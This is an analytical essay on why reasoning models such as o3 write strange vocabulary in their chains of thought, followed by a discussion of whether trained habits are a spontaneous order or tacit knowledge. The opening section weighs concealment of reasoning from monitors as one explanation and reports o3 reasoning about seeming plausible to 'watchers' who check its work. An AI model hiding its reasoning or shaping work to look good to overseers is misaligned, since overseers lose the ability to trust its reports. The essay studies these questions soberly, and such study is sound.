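1a3orn also sees no way for concealment to develop if developers don't train the model on the content of its reasoning. That condition doesn't fully hold for o3, because its safety training acted on the reasoning text. The counts are therefore better evidence than this argument. They make concealment an unlikely explanation for the vocabulary in general, though they can't rule it out in a particular passage.

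The same figures count against conflicting tendencies as the main cause. Science questions are close to what reasoning models are trained on, so training should have had time to reconcile routines that clash on them. As Kou and colleagues note, Schoen and colleagues also found that unusual terms became more common during reinforcement training. 1a3orn's version of the explanation predicts no large increase.

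Drift is harder to test. DeepSeek found that rewarding R1 for keeping to one language slightly lowered its performance, and 1a3orn takes this as a sign that drift can't be the whole explanation. But adding any second objective may lower performance, because it competes with the first, and mixing two human languages differs from writing "illusions" a dozen times. The result is compatible with a good deal of drift in o3.

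A weak form of the better-language explanation is probably true of some words. In one transcript, o3 considers how to appear plausible to "watchers", apparently meaning people who might examine its work. Another of its terms, "autop", was almost absent at the start of reinforcement training and became much more common. o3 used it loosely for the programs that run and grade its tests. A patient reader can work out what words like these mean, but a few pieces of jargon don't amount to a new language.

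Even shorthand that looks efficient may not save tokens. DeepSeek V3.2, whose training penalised length, sometimes abbreviates names when it solves puzzles, such as writing "Dg" for "Dog", although "Dg" takes two tokens and "Dog" takes one. One passage takes 92 tokens with the abbreviations and would have taken 89 with the words written out. If the length penalty had led the model to invent a compressed language, it should have avoided abbreviations that add tokens. V3.2 is more likely to be imitating notes written by people, for whom fewer letters do save effort.

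### Taking the strange text away

Most of the six explanations differ on what happens when the odd text is removed. Jozdien, a researcher finishing a paper on the subject, replied to 1a3orn that removing it would probably make a model somewhat worse, but not much. The paper's experiments tested 14 models on difficult science questions. Of the ten reasoning models, all but Anthropic's Claude models sometimes wrote illegible reasoning, then answered in normal language. DeepSeek-V3, the model R1 was built from, almost never wrote illegibly, so reinforcement training is a likely cause.

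The removal test cut off QwQ's reasoning where it first became illegible and made the model answer from the text before that point. Wrong answers increased by 36%. This seems to contradict the by-product explanation, which predicts little or no loss of accuracy.

However, the cut removed everything after the first illegible stretch, including any clear reasoning that followed. Stopping a model early should make it less accurate whether or not its reasoning is legible. A better control would cut legible chains of thought at the same point and compare the drops in accuracy, or delete only the illegible stretches and let the model continue. Without such a control, the 36% is at best an upper limit on what the strange text contributed, since some of the loss must come from removing ordinary text.

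A second experiment compared the legible and illegible answers among 100 that QwQ gave to each question. Within a question, legibility had almost no correlation with correctness (0.06 on average). If illegible text were a better medium for thought, the illegible answers should have been correct more often. A model may become illegible when an attempt is already going badly, which would hide a small benefit, but a large one should still have been visible.

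Illegibility was also more common on harder questions, even after controlling for the length of the reasoning. That fits context refresh, since a model gets stuck more often on hard problems, but it fits almost as well with the idea that illegibility is a by-product of long rollouts.

Jozdien's own interpretation is a variant not quite covered by the list of six. A language model runs through all its layers once for every token it writes, so even meaningless words could be useful for the extra computation they allow. The Sokoban agent seems to gain extra computation in the same way when it moves in circles.

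### What is left

None of these removal experiments involved o3, and QwQ's illegible reasoning may be a different phenomenon. The debate continued in 2026, partly over how typical o3 is. Some participants argued that a model's language will drift whenever training rewards only results. Others pointed out that reasoning models from many other developers write something close to ordinary English, including some that probably received more reinforcement training than o3. The first group replied that those developers may have trained their models to be readable. Companies disclose too little about their training for outsiders to settle this. GPT-5's reasoning also contains "marinade" and "illusions", but it may have inherited them from o3 or a shared base model, so it hardly counts as a second case.

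The 2026 discussion also produced evidence that o3's long repetitions came mostly from safety training, which followed the reinforcement that taught it to solve problems. If so, its single odd words and long repetitions need separate explanations. The odd words were already spreading during the earlier reinforcement, and drift or useful jargon could account for them. The repetitions look more like a by-product of safety training, though most people had assumed they came from an earlier stage.

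Concealment and a superior private language are the weakest of the six as general explanations, and conflicting tendencies can't explain much of the increase. By-product, drift and context refresh all remain plausible, and they may describe different stages of the same process. 1a3orn suggests that an odd phrase might begin as an accident, spread because it breaks up repetitive reasoning, and end up as part of how the model thinks. That would be an exaptation, and a removal test at the end would not show how the phrase began.

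A substitution test could narrow down what the repetitions do now. Researchers would take a chain of thought with a long run of "disclaim" in it and let the model continue from three versions: the original, one without the run, and one with an equally long run of dots. If the model did equally well from all three, the run would not be helping. If it did worse without the run but just as well with the dots, it would need the length but not the words. The run could then be serving as a break or as extra computation. Comparing chains that were stuck before the run with chains that were going well could distinguish these uses, because a break should help mainly when the model is stuck, while extra computation could help in both cases. Only OpenAI could run this test on o3, because it has not released the model's weights, but anyone could try it with QwQ.

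## Is trained behaviour a spontaneous order?

Some thinkers in economics and law have long given the benefit of the doubt to practices that nobody designed, such as languages, money and customs. They argue that these practices work well and that reformers who replace them often destroy knowledge without noticing. If the same is true of trained models, odd habits such as o3's vocabulary deserve some trust even before an experiment shows that they help.

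### Order without a designer

A spontaneous order is a pattern that results from many separate adjustments without anyone designing it. Adam Ferguson, an eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher, described such patterns as the result of human action but not of human design. *The Tradition of Spontaneous Order* (Barry, 1982) places them between deliberate creations, such as a statute, and natural events, such as the weather.

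Carl Menger, an Austrian economist, explained in 1883 how money could arise in this way, without any trader meaning to create it. People who barter have to find someone who both has what they want and wants what they have. Some goods are easier to pass on than others, so a few shrewd traders begin to accept the easier ones even when they have no use for them. Each trader who does the same makes those goods even easier to pass on, until nearly everyone takes them in payment.

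Friedrich Hayek, the idea's main advocate in the twentieth century, was mostly interested in what it implies about knowledge. When tin becomes scarce, its price rises and people who use tin buy less of it. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Friedrich Hayek* recounts, they don't need to know whether a source of tin has been lost or someone has found a new use for the metal. They only need to know the price, so nobody has to gather all the relevant knowledge in one place.

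Hayek contrasted orders that grow in this way with organisations that people make. A firm or a household has a single ranked set of aims, and one can judge it by how well it achieves them. A market connects many firms and households and has no aim of its own. According to Barry, Hayek called the market a "catallaxy" and kept "economy" for something that serves one set of aims. He accepted that grown orders and organisations always exist side by side, but warned that we cannot mix them "in any way we like" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Friedrich Hayek*).

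### How a pattern arises and why it lasts

Edna Ullmann-Margalit's *Invisible-hand explanations* (1978) distinguishes explaining how a pattern arose from explaining why it persists. The title refers to Adam Smith's image of an invisible hand that turns private decisions into a public benefit. What she calls an aggregate explanation adds up the actions of individuals who neither foresee nor intend the result.

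Her most detailed example is Thomas Schelling's model of segregation, which Curren (1987) sets out in *Invisible-Hand Explanations Reconsidered*. Seventy people, 35 black and 35 white, live along a line in random order. Each wants only to avoid being in a minority among the nearest houses, four on either side. Anyone dissatisfied moves to the nearest place that meets this condition. After two rounds of moves everyone is satisfied, and the line is divided into six segregated clusters. Nobody asked for segregation, so the model also shows that people need not want the order they create without design.

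In the other kind of explanation, which Ullmann-Margalit calls functional-evolutionary, a practice lasts because it helps the society that has it. The rain ceremonies of the Hopi, for example, may have lasted because they bring a scattered people together. She considers the two kinds complementary, since an aggregate explanation gives "a chronicle of emergence" and a functional-evolutionary one explains why the pattern continues.

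Curren is less satisfied with this division. Ullmann-Margalit also expects aggregate explanations to show why a pattern sustains itself, but Curren replies that a pattern's history may not show this. He says we also have to explain how its parts work together now, as a mechanic explains an engine by what the carburettor and the ignition each contribute. This is close to Cummins's idea of a causal role.

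In a trained model, the aggregate explanation of a habit is the series of updates that made it more common. The functional-evolutionary explanation is the habit's reinforced effect, if it has one. During training, both describe the same process, because the updates that build a habit also maintain it. The comparison with society no longer holds once training ends. People in a market may give up a useless custom because it keeps costing them money, but a finished model keeps its useless habits until somebody retrains it.

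### The argument for trained models

Applied to an unplanned behaviour, the argument for trust has four steps:

1. Nobody designed the behaviour.
2. It arose from a great many small adjustments, each of which responded to what happened in particular attempts.
3. Training discarded what failed.
4. A pattern with this history probably holds information that the model's makers lack.

People should therefore presume that the behaviour is useful until they have evidence that it is not.

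By definition, nobody designed the behaviour, but that doesn't establish much. Developers choose the questions, the reward and the loss formula, and these choices can produce a habit nobody wanted, as happened with OpenAI's goblins.

The claim about small adjustments is also true in a sense. R1-Zero's training made 10,400 updates, and nobody decided how each one should change the model's phrasing. But in Menger's story the adjustments come from traders who each know their own situation and pursue their own interests, whereas in reinforcement training a single program collects all the scores and changes all the parameters.

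### One reward instead of many aims

The comparison with a market is weakest on the source of the reward. Hayek wrote in 1945 that if people's preferences are given and all the available means are known, the problem of how best to use those means is "purely one of logic". He thought that societies face a different problem, because no single mind has all this information. In reinforcement training, one company chooses the reward, so the preferences are given from the start. A training run therefore resembles what Hayek called an economy more than a catallaxy, even though the logical problem is far too hard for anyone to solve by hand.

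Hayek regarded markets as spontaneous even though governments enforce the contracts and property rights they depend on. A defender of the analogy could therefore treat the reward as part of a similar legal framework, within which the model's habits develop. But a reward for correct answers does much more than a legal framework, because it settles what counts as success, while contract law leaves traders free to decide what they want.

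A more technical reply compares training signals with prices. Backpropagation, the procedure that computes an update, produces one number for each parameter w:

∂L/∂w

The partial derivative of the loss L with respect to a weight w is the rate at which L would change if w alone changed slightly. It sums up how the rest of the network influences the effect of w on L, much as the price of tin sums up events that the buyer knows nothing about. The update to w needs no other information about distant parts of the network.

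Gradients do resemble prices, but the training program derives them all from a single loss that the developers defined, while prices come from bargains between people who want different things. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on Hayek stresses that the information in a price does not exist until buyers and sellers have made and refused offers. Hayek thought that no computer could calculate the right price of tin, but a developer with enough computing power could calculate every gradient from the data and the loss.

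Even a firm with one set of aims may have office routines that no manager planned, and some may be valuable. Trained behaviour could be like these routines. If so, the analogy with spontaneous order would support a weaker conclusion, because the main reason for trusting a market is that it uses knowledge scattered among many people, and a firm's routines may not use any such knowledge.

### Whose knowledge would it be?

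A single model contains nothing like traders who each know something the others don't. Its parameters have no private information or interests. But scattered knowledge could come from three sources, each of which gives the analogy some support.

The most important source is the training text. Language is one of Hayek's examples of a spontaneous order, and a base model learns from the writing of millions of people who knew different things. A habit that a model inherits from this text may reflect experience that no developer has. But a habit that was useful to the writers in their circumstances may not be useful to the model. For example, people taking notes shorten words to save effort, but DeepSeek V3.2's abbreviations sometimes use extra tokens. The training text also gives no reason to trust habits that reinforcement created or greatly increased.

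Rollouts provide another kind of local knowledge. Each one shows whether an approach worked on a particular question, and no developer could read all of the roughly 5.3 million used to train R1-Zero. If each correctness score is a yes or a no, these scores contained at most 5.3 million bits, or about 660 kilobytes. That is more than enough to shape habits in ways that the developers could not have written down in advance. But the scores record only whether answers met the verifier's fixed standard, whereas prices reflect what many people would give up to obtain something.

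The analogy is strongest when a company trains a model on users' reactions, because each user knows whether an answer helped with their own problem. If the company rewards answers that users like, the reward combines this scattered knowledge. But the company still decides which reactions to count and how to weigh them against its other aims, and users may like an answer that is wrong.

### What survival is evidence of

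Whether training discarded what failed depends on who bears the consequences of failure. In Hayek's account, markets discard bad ideas because the people who try them lose their own money. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that this pressure weakens when officials make mistakes with other people's money. Similarly, a model's habit can waste a user's time without lowering the model's reward. Training penalises only what lowers the score, and the length bias in GRPO shows that it doesn't reliably remove even useless text from wrong answers.

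Barry sees a related danger in the theory itself. Anyone who doubts that reason can judge a whole system of rules may end up accepting the existing rules simply because they grew. He points out that the price system coordinates people's plans in a market, but that law has no obvious equivalent. A legal system may survive without serving anyone well, and undesigned evolution can lead to dead ends. Menger had already observed in 1883 that common law, which grows case by case, had often harmed the common good and that legislation had often improved it. In his view, a law's value depends on its usefulness and not on its origin.

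In *Ulysses and the Sirens*, the social theorist Jon Elster objects to a similar habit among Marxists, who he says assume that every institution under capitalism serves capitalist interests and exists for that reason. When an institution plainly harms those interests, they can say that it helps in the long run. Elster replies that a society can also produce patterns that destroy it. Someone who defends a model's useless habit by suggesting that it must help on harder tasks reasons the same way, unless they test the model on those tasks.

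Elster's main complaint about explaining institutions by their benefits was that such explanations give no mechanism by which the benefit keeps the institution going. Reinforcement training has such a mechanism, so explaining a model's habit by its effects is better justified than similar explanations in most of sociology. But the mechanism explains only why habits that raise the score persist, and those habits don't necessarily benefit anyone.

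How much survival counts in a habit's favour depends on how many useless habits training also keeps. Suppose that before training, a proportion u of habits would help the score. Training keeps a proportion k of the helpful habits and a proportion m of the useless ones. The chance that a surviving habit is helpful is then

uk / (uk + (1 − u)m)

If one habit in five would help, and training keeps 90% of those, the result varies widely with m:

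| Useless habits that training keeps (m) | Chance that a surviving habit is helpful |
|---|---|
| 5% | 82% |
| 30% | 43% |
| 90% | 20% |

In the last row, survival is no evidence of usefulness, because the chance is the same as before training. These numbers are invented, but they suggest when it is reasonable to presume that a surviving behaviour is useful. Each circle slightly lowers the Sokoban agent's reward, so training has some tendency to remove useless circling, and if the circling survives, that is some evidence that it is useful. An extra "wait" does not lower the reward if the reward depends only on the final answer and the response stays within the length limit, so its survival is much weaker evidence.

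### Writers who apply the idea to AI

*Spontaneous Order* (Sternberg, 2025), a paper from the Institute of Economic Affairs, a British free-market think tank, gives the trained program AlphaZero as an example of a spontaneous order. AlphaZero, made by the AI company DeepMind, learned chess, the Japanese game shogi and Go by playing millions of games against itself. It became the strongest chess player in history after about nine hours of training. Sternberg says the order in such cases emerged "without a coordinating agent".

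Her own definition makes this hard to accept. She writes that a spontaneous order exists when many dispersed elements interact and produce a pattern that no coordinator arranged. She adds that self-correction alone does not make a system spontaneous, since a heating system with a thermostat corrects itself and is plainly designed. AlphaZero's training is a much more elaborate system of this kind, because DeepMind built the program that plays the games, compares the results with a fixed aim and adjusts the network.

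Sternberg's discussion of serialised novels raises a further difficulty. Victorian readers responded independently to each instalment, and authors sometimes changed the story as a result. The critic Paul Cantor called this a spontaneous order because no single mind controlled the whole process. Sternberg disagrees, because the responses mattered only when whoever was writing the next chapters took them into account. Likewise, game results matter in AlphaZero's training only because the training program uses them to change the network.

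She could answer that a training program, unlike a story's author, has no intentions. Nobody at DeepMind chose AlphaZero's favourite openings, so its style of play is undesigned in that respect. But Sternberg briefly describes spontaneous order in human institutions as "the unintended coordination of intentional action". DeepMind intended AlphaZero to play well, and AlphaZero trained by playing against itself, so there were no separate parties whose plans could come to fit together.

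Sternberg's *Spontaneous Order* quotes DeepMind as saying that AlphaZero knew the basic rules of each game, but the institute's announcement of the paper describes the program as learning without any programmed rules. The difference matters because the rules define winning, which training rewarded.

*The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents* (2025) uses Hayek more carefully, but to discuss how AI agents influence people. It argues that science and markets are valuable because both let people learn from many independent attempts. It also argues that such processes are necessary for human welfare, though it doesn't claim they are sufficient. Because the learners are people, the argument doesn't depend on whether a trained model's habits are a spontaneous order.

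### A society inside one model

The objection that a single model has no separate agents would be weaker if the model contained something like a group of people with different views. Kim, Lai and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* that reasoning models simulate such a group. They gave 8,262 problems to R1, QwQ and several models without reasoning training, then used another language model to look for signs of conversation in the answers, including asking and answering questions, shifting point of view, disagreeing, and reconciling opposed views.

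The reasoning models did more of this even after the researchers adjusted for length. Self-questioning was 34.5 percentage points more common in R1's answers than in DeepSeek-V3's, and 45.9 points more common in QwQ's than in a comparable Qwen model's. R1 also showed more of these habits on harder problems, which could mean that the habits help or only that difficulty produces them.

To look for an effect on accuracy, Kim and colleagues used a smaller Llama model trained to imitate R1. One of its features, identified with a sparse autoencoder, is typically active on words such as "Oh!" that express surprise in conversation. They strengthened or weakened this feature while the model attempted 1,024 problems from Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. With 25, 30, 3 and 4 and a target of 32, one solution is (30 − 25 + 3) × 4.

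| Change to the feature | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| Weakened | 23.8% |
| Unchanged | 27.1% |
| Strengthened | 54.8% |

The doubling shows that the feature can affect reasoning, but it is less informative about what the habit normally contributes. Weakening the feature lowered accuracy by only 3.3 percentage points, or about 34 problems, which suggests that the unaltered model gained little from it. The large improvement came from adding the feature at every token, whereas it is active on only 0.016% of tokens in ordinary text. Adding it at even greater strength lowered accuracy.

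The effect also seems to depend more on this particular feature than on conversation in general. Strengthening a randomly chosen conversational feature raised accuracy by only about four percentage points more than strengthening a random feature of another kind. Strengthening the surprise feature made the model check its results and abandon failed approaches more often, which helps in Countdown. The model had learned its conversational habits by imitating R1, so the experiment can't show why reinforcement favoured them in R1.

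A separate experiment examined reinforcement directly. The researchers trained a small Qwen base model on Countdown for 250 steps with the reward

R = 0.9 × accuracy + 0.1 × format

where accuracy and format are each 1 or 0. Nothing in the reward mentioned conversation. Accuracy rose from near zero to about 58%, while self-questioning and disagreement became more common. By step 120 the model was writing "we" and seemed to alternate between two characters, one trying out combinations and the other doubting whether a solution existed.

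This is good evidence that reinforcement can increase conversational habits without rewarding them directly, but it doesn't show whether they increased because they helped. They could have increased because they accompanied useful checking or, if the answers grew longer, because there was more room for questions. Shifts of viewpoint became less common again after about step 160. Kim and colleagues think the model needed fewer of them by then, but the reward did not penalise extra shifts, so it is not obvious why they declined.

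The researchers then tried giving models the habit in advance. They fine-tuned one copy of the Qwen model on dialogues between imaginary characters and another on monologues about the same problems, then trained both on Countdown. At step 40, the dialogue copy solved about 38% of problems and the monologue copy 28%. With a small Llama model, the gap was wider, at 40% to 18% after 150 steps. Kim and colleagues conclude that the conversational structure itself causes the improvement, but they also note that the two kinds of model eventually converge.

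The sample texts suggest another explanation. In the dialogue, the characters try 5 × 4, see that 20 is not 32, and start again. The monologue goes straight to the solution. Training on such dialogues also exposes a model to mistakes and recoveries, which help in a game of trial and error. Monologues with the same number of false starts would make a fairer comparison.

Even if conversation does help, it doesn't follow that the model contains a society of the kind Hayek described. All the voices come from one network and have access to the same preceding text, so none of them has private knowledge. The researchers' judge did well at counting the speakers in 1,196 human debates with the names removed. But those debates really had several speakers, and a judge that counts them correctly may also find several characters in a text by one author who argues with himself.

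The best reply is that a single network may fail to use everything it has learned. A change of viewpoint could bring out knowledge that a monologue would leave unused, much as trade makes use of what different people know. Some evidence supports this. Strengthening the surprise feature activated a wider range of features related to different kinds of expertise, even after adjustment for length. But the study does not show that the extra expertise solved the problems. Reconciliation of opposed views also barely increased during training, so the voices in the small Qwen model competed more than they coordinated.

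Kim and colleagues draw on research into human groups and on Marvin Minsky's idea of the mind as a society of simple agents. They don't mention or cite Hayek. *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2025) cites him, but it is about several models working together.

### Hide-and-seek with several agents

In an early OpenAI experiment, the agents were separate, at least while they played. Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019), in *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, trained teams of one to three hiders and one to three seekers in a simulated space with walls, boxes and ramps. Each agent saw only what was in front of it and unobstructed. Hiders received a reward of 1 when all of them were hidden and −1 when a seeker could see any of them, and seekers received the opposite. The agents received no reward for using objects.

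At first, the hiding agents ran away and the seeking agents chased them. After about 25 million games, the hiders were building shelters out of boxes and locking them in place. Another 75 million games later, the seekers had learned to use ramps to climb in, and within 10 million more the hiders had learned to move the ramps to the edge of the play area and lock them there. The researchers expected no new strategies after this. But after 380 million games in total, the seekers were using the locked ramps to climb onto boxes and then riding the boxes to the shelter. The hiders responded by locking all the boxes before they built anything.

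This resembles a spontaneous order more closely than anything in a single model does. Each team's behaviour changed the conditions that the other had to adapt to, and nobody planned the sequence. But the agents were less independent than traders, because they shared one set of parameters, and a second network with access to the whole scene estimated how well each agent was doing during training. The shared parameters were not necessary, since agents with separate ones went through the same six stages, but more slowly.

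Baker and colleagues also describe a division of labour, in which hiders often fetched different boxes for the same shelter. Teams of three locked 36% more boxes during preparation than a hider working alone. Three hiders would probably lock more than one even without coordinating, so the separate fetching is better evidence of a division of labour than the count. The hiders shared a team reward, which makes them more like a firm than a market. The two teams' aims were directly opposed, so their interaction lacked the mutual benefit that Hayek saw in trade.

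Box riding best supports the claim that trained behaviour can hold information its makers lack. It worked because agents could push themselves along even when off the ground, and any box they held moved with them. The researchers had written these rules without foreseeing the result. But the behaviour was useful only to the seekers, and someone who wanted realistic hide-and-seek would call it a fault in the simulator. New strategies also did not always leave their users better off than before. The hiders' reward kept falling after they had learned to lock the boxes, probably because small teams ran out of time. Such a strategy can persist because giving it up would make things worse, even if everyone was better off before the contest reached that stage.

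A more recent paper, *Collective order from language models without communication, memory or shared context* (Wang, 2026), simulates particles that move in opposite directions through three lanes. Each particle has only a goal, and a language model sets the probabilities of its moves. Mixed traffic sorts itself into one-way lanes, although the models weren't trained to produce them and the particles can't communicate and have no memory. This fits Sternberg's definition better than AlphaZero does, since many separate choices produce a pattern that nobody arranged. But the lanes are a property of the traffic rather than a habit of any one model, so a history of rewards doesn't explain them.

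## Can a behaviour hold knowledge that nobody can state?

According to the argument from spontaneous order, a behaviour can be trusted because of how it arose. Another argument draws an analogy with skilled people, who often do things well without being able to say how. If trained models have tacit knowledge of this kind, a habit may be sound even if neither the model nor its developers can explain it.

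### Knowing more than one can tell

*Where Polanyi Meets Galois* (Chuma, Otsuka and colleagues, 2026) recounts how the philosopher Michael Polanyi opened his 1966 account of tacit knowing with the example of faces. People can pick out a familiar face among a thousand but usually can't say how they do it. A police witness can build a likeness by choosing a nose, mouth and hairline from a set of drawings, but only by recognising which drawings match. Polanyi concluded that "we can know more than we can tell". He also noted that a pianist who focuses on his fingers falters, so examining a skill can disrupt it.

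Gilbert Ryle argued in the 1940s that knowing how to do something is different from knowing facts about it. If every intelligent act required someone to consult a rule first, then consulting that rule would require another rule, since people can do that well or badly too, and so on without end. People must therefore be able to use some skills without consulting rules. An observer may still be able to write down rules for such a skill, such as a recipe for a dish that a cook has always made without one.

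Hayek's "The Use of Knowledge in Society" (1945) is mainly about knowledge scattered across a market, much of which can be put into words. A shipper who knows which steamers sail half empty, for example, could easily tell someone. But Hayek adds that people constantly use symbols and rules they don't understand.

The sociologist Harry Collins (2010) divided tacit knowledge into three kinds, according to what keeps people from stating it. The last column of the table applies his division to trained models.

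| Kind | Why it is unstated | Could people make it explicit? | Possible case in a trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relational | Nobody has tried, or someone is keeping it secret | Yes | A habit that nobody has studied |
| Somatic | Human bodies and brains have limits | In principle, as with the physics of cycling, but a rider couldn't calculate fast enough to use it | A calculation too long for a person to follow |
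| Collective | It belongs to the shared practice of a community | Nobody knows how | A sense of which joke suits which reader |

A model's weights and the program that runs them specify everything it does, so saying that nobody can state what a model knows must mean that nobody can state it in terms a person can understand. Many unexplained habits may be relational cases. The Sokoban agent's circles were also unexplained until researchers ran the experiments.

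### Davies's conditions

Polanyi's phrase doesn't specify what must be true inside a system for it to know something tacitly, but the philosopher Martin Davies proposed conditions in 1990. *What Do Large Language Models Know?* (Budding, 2025) applies them to language models. Davies wanted a middle category between explicit knowledge, where a system looks up a stored rule, and mere conformity, where its behaviour happens to fit one. Budding gives the example of a network that tells cats from dogs. Its answers may fit both the rule that pointed ears mean a cat and the rule that slit pupils do, and the answers alone don't show which rule, if either, describes how the network works.

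On Davies's account, a system has tacit knowledge of a rule if it meets three conditions:

1. **Semantic description.** Its inputs and outputs have meanings.
2. **Causal systematicity.** Where several pairs of inputs and outputs share a pattern, a common internal mechanism produces them. For instance, one mechanism should handle every question that depends on the Eiffel Tower being in Paris, instead of a separately memorised answer for each wording.
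3. **Syntactic structure.** Inputs of the same kind share an internal property that engages this mechanism.

Davies thought neural networks fail the third condition, because they represent "coffee" slightly differently in "drinking coffee" and "a cup of coffee". Budding replies that a weaker condition is enough for language models. The models represent words as lists of numbers, and words with similar meanings get similar lists. This can lead to similar processing even if no property is exactly the same.

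Her evidence for the second condition comes from experiments by Meng and colleagues (2022) on GPT-J, an early language model. They edited a small part of the network to change one fact, such as the city where the Eiffel Tower stands. The model's answers to reworded questions usually changed too, while its answers about other things mostly stayed the same. If the model had memorised each answer separately, only its answer to the wording used in the edit would have changed.

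Budding calls this evidence preliminary. Some edits did not carry over to new wordings, and some affected unrelated facts. Hase and colleagues (2023) found that edits elsewhere in the network worked about as well, so the method may not reliably locate the mechanism.

A larger gap separates this evidence from the claim about unexplained habits. Anyone can say where the Eiffel Tower is, so GPT-J's knowledge is tacit only in how the network stores it. Davies's conditions also don't require a rule to be true or useful. After a successful edit, GPT-J met them just as well for a false claim. If a single mechanism produced all of ChatGPT's goblins, it would meet the condition of causal systematicity too. The conditions can show that a habit has a systematic cause, but not that the habit is good. Budding herself sets aside the question of whether "knowledge" is the right word.

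### The argument from tacit knowledge

The case for respecting unexplained behaviour has two premises and two conclusions:

1. Skill can outrun statement.
2. Reward selects performance, not explanation.
3. So a behaviour can be sound although neither the model nor its makers can say why.
4. So a missing explanation is weak evidence that there is no reason for the behaviour.

AlphaZero clearly illustrates the first premise, because it plays chess better than any human but can't produce a sentence. The second premise is true of any training that scores only results. Some developers also reward readable reasoning, but readable text isn't always a true explanation.

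The first conclusion follows, since it is only that such behaviour is possible. Mathematics offers an example of a sound result that people did not at first understand. Chuma and colleagues describe how work with the AI model Fable in July 2026 produced a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a problem in algebra. A brief calculation confirms it, but the mathematician Terence Tao remarked that it looked like a "massive miracle" when presented this way, and he wrote his own account to make sense of it.

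The second conclusion depends on how hard people have looked for an explanation. The formula for habits that survive training also gives the chance that an unexplained habit is useful, if we replace the proportions kept with the proportions left unexplained. Suppose again that one habit in five is useful, and that 95% of the useless habits remain unexplained because people will invent a purpose for the other 5%.

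| How hard people have looked | Useful habits still unexplained | Chance that an unexplained habit is useful |
|---|---|---|
| Hardly at all | 90% | 19% |
| A few tests | 60% | 14% |
| A thorough search | 20% | 5% |

The numbers are invented, but the pattern is general. The lack of an explanation is good evidence that a habit is useless if people have searched thoroughly for one, but almost no evidence if nobody has looked. The chance that the habit is useful doesn't rise above the original 20% in any row. The argument is therefore a reason not to dismiss a habit merely because it is unexplained, but it gives no reason to think that the habit is useful.

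For the same reason, the argument defends both useless habits and useful ones. For months nobody could explain the goblins, and the argument would have defended them as well as it defended the Sokoban agent's circles. To tell such cases apart, a defender needs independent evidence of skill. We credit a pianist with tacit knowledge because we have heard her play, but that is evidence of skill in her playing, not in her habit of humming along. Similarly, R1-Zero's accuracy is evidence that its methods work as a whole, but not that each of its phrases helps.

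Habit and success are more closely linked in chess, where every move changes the position, so an odd move by AlphaZero deserves study. But even in chess, some oddities may have no hidden purpose. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023) points out that AlphaZero's training did not penalise slow wins, and that AlphaZero sometimes wins slowly where a human would simplify the position and finish the game.

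The best independent evidence comes from testing the habit by removing it or substituting something else. If the habit passes, people can reasonably rely on it before they know how it works. Doctors had seen aspirin relieve pain, and they prescribed it for decades before anyone discovered its mechanism.

### Are the valuable capabilities the unexplainable ones?

In *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones*, Cheng (2026) makes the much stronger claim that a language model's valuable capabilities are exactly those that no set of human-readable rules can fully capture.

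Cheng's proof is by contradiction. If people could fully explain a language model, a set of readable rules would describe its behaviour on every input. Those rules would be equivalent to an expert system, a type of program popular in the 1980s, which developers built by interviewing specialists and turning their knowledge into if-then rules. But expert systems have proved weaker than language models, so he concludes that no such set of rules can cover everything a language model does.

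The history of expert systems shows only that the rules people wrote were inadequate. A set of rules that matched a language model on every input would, by definition, be as capable as the model. Cheng set out to prove that no such set could be readable, and he would still have to show that.

Even if the proof worked, it would show only that some of what a model does has no full explanation. That part isn't necessarily the valuable one, since it could include the model's worst behaviours as well as its best. A capability also keeps its value when somebody explains it. If circling gives the Sokoban agent time to plan, it works just as well after researchers discover this.

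Cheng also offers a reason why tacit knowledge can't be written down as rules. In the *Zhuangzi*, an ancient Chinese text, Cook Ding carves an ox with perfect skill. The best angle for his wrist depends on the gap between the bones, which depends on how deep the blade has gone, which depends on the force he used, and so on. Cheng argues that separate rules can't capture variables that continuously affect one another. He therefore rejects Collins's view that people could in principle write down the physics of cycling.

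The interaction of billions of weights makes a language model very hard to understand, but it doesn't make a description impossible in principle. A few short equations describe how planets all pull on one another, even though solving those equations takes approximation. Moreover, a language model runs on a digital computer, which applies fixed rules to numbers of limited precision.

There may never be a complete explanation of a large model that a person could follow. Cheng accepts that partial explanations are valuable, but he advises people to distrust systems they can't explain and to limit what those systems can do.

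### What grandmasters learned from AlphaZero

Schut and colleagues tested whether people could learn something from AlphaZero that human chess players did not already know. They looked for concepts, which they represented as directions in the network's internal activity. Before it moves, AlphaZero searches through possible continuations and prefers one of them. The researchers compared the activity along the preferred line, z⁺, with the activity along a rejected one, z⁻, and looked for the simplest vector v that separated them:

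minimise ‖v‖₁ subject to v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ at every step t

The term ‖v‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of v's entries. Minimising it sets most of the entries to zero, which removes irrelevant information. The inequality requires the concept to be at least as strong in the preferred line as in the rejected one. The researchers reversed the inequality for plans that avoid something.

This procedure produced many candidates, including familiar ideas and patterns that applied to only one position. The researchers therefore tested whether an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero could learn each concept from example positions, and learn more from them than from random positions. This step removed 97.6% of the candidates. They then removed 27.1% of the remainder because AlphaZero's games did not represent those concepts consistently better than human games did, which left fewer than 2% of the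 original candidates.

Four grandmasters took part: Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Each first solved puzzles based on three or four concepts, then studied AlphaZero's preferred lines for those puzzles, and finally solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after | Puzzles shown in all three phases |
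|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% | 36 |
| 2 | 33% | 58% | 36 |
| 3 | 25% | 42% | 36 |
| 4 | 38% | 44% | 48 |

All four players improved, but they were tested on few puzzles. The percentages fit 12 puzzles per phase for the first three players and 16 for the fourth, who got only one more right in the second phase. That would make the total 13 correct out of 52 before and 24 out of 52 after.

The study describes no control group. The new puzzles may have been easier, or the grandmasters may have become better at guessing AlphaZero's moves in general without learning the particular concepts. The researchers could have checked this by teaching some players with random positions from AlphaZero's games, as they did when teaching the weaker version of the program.

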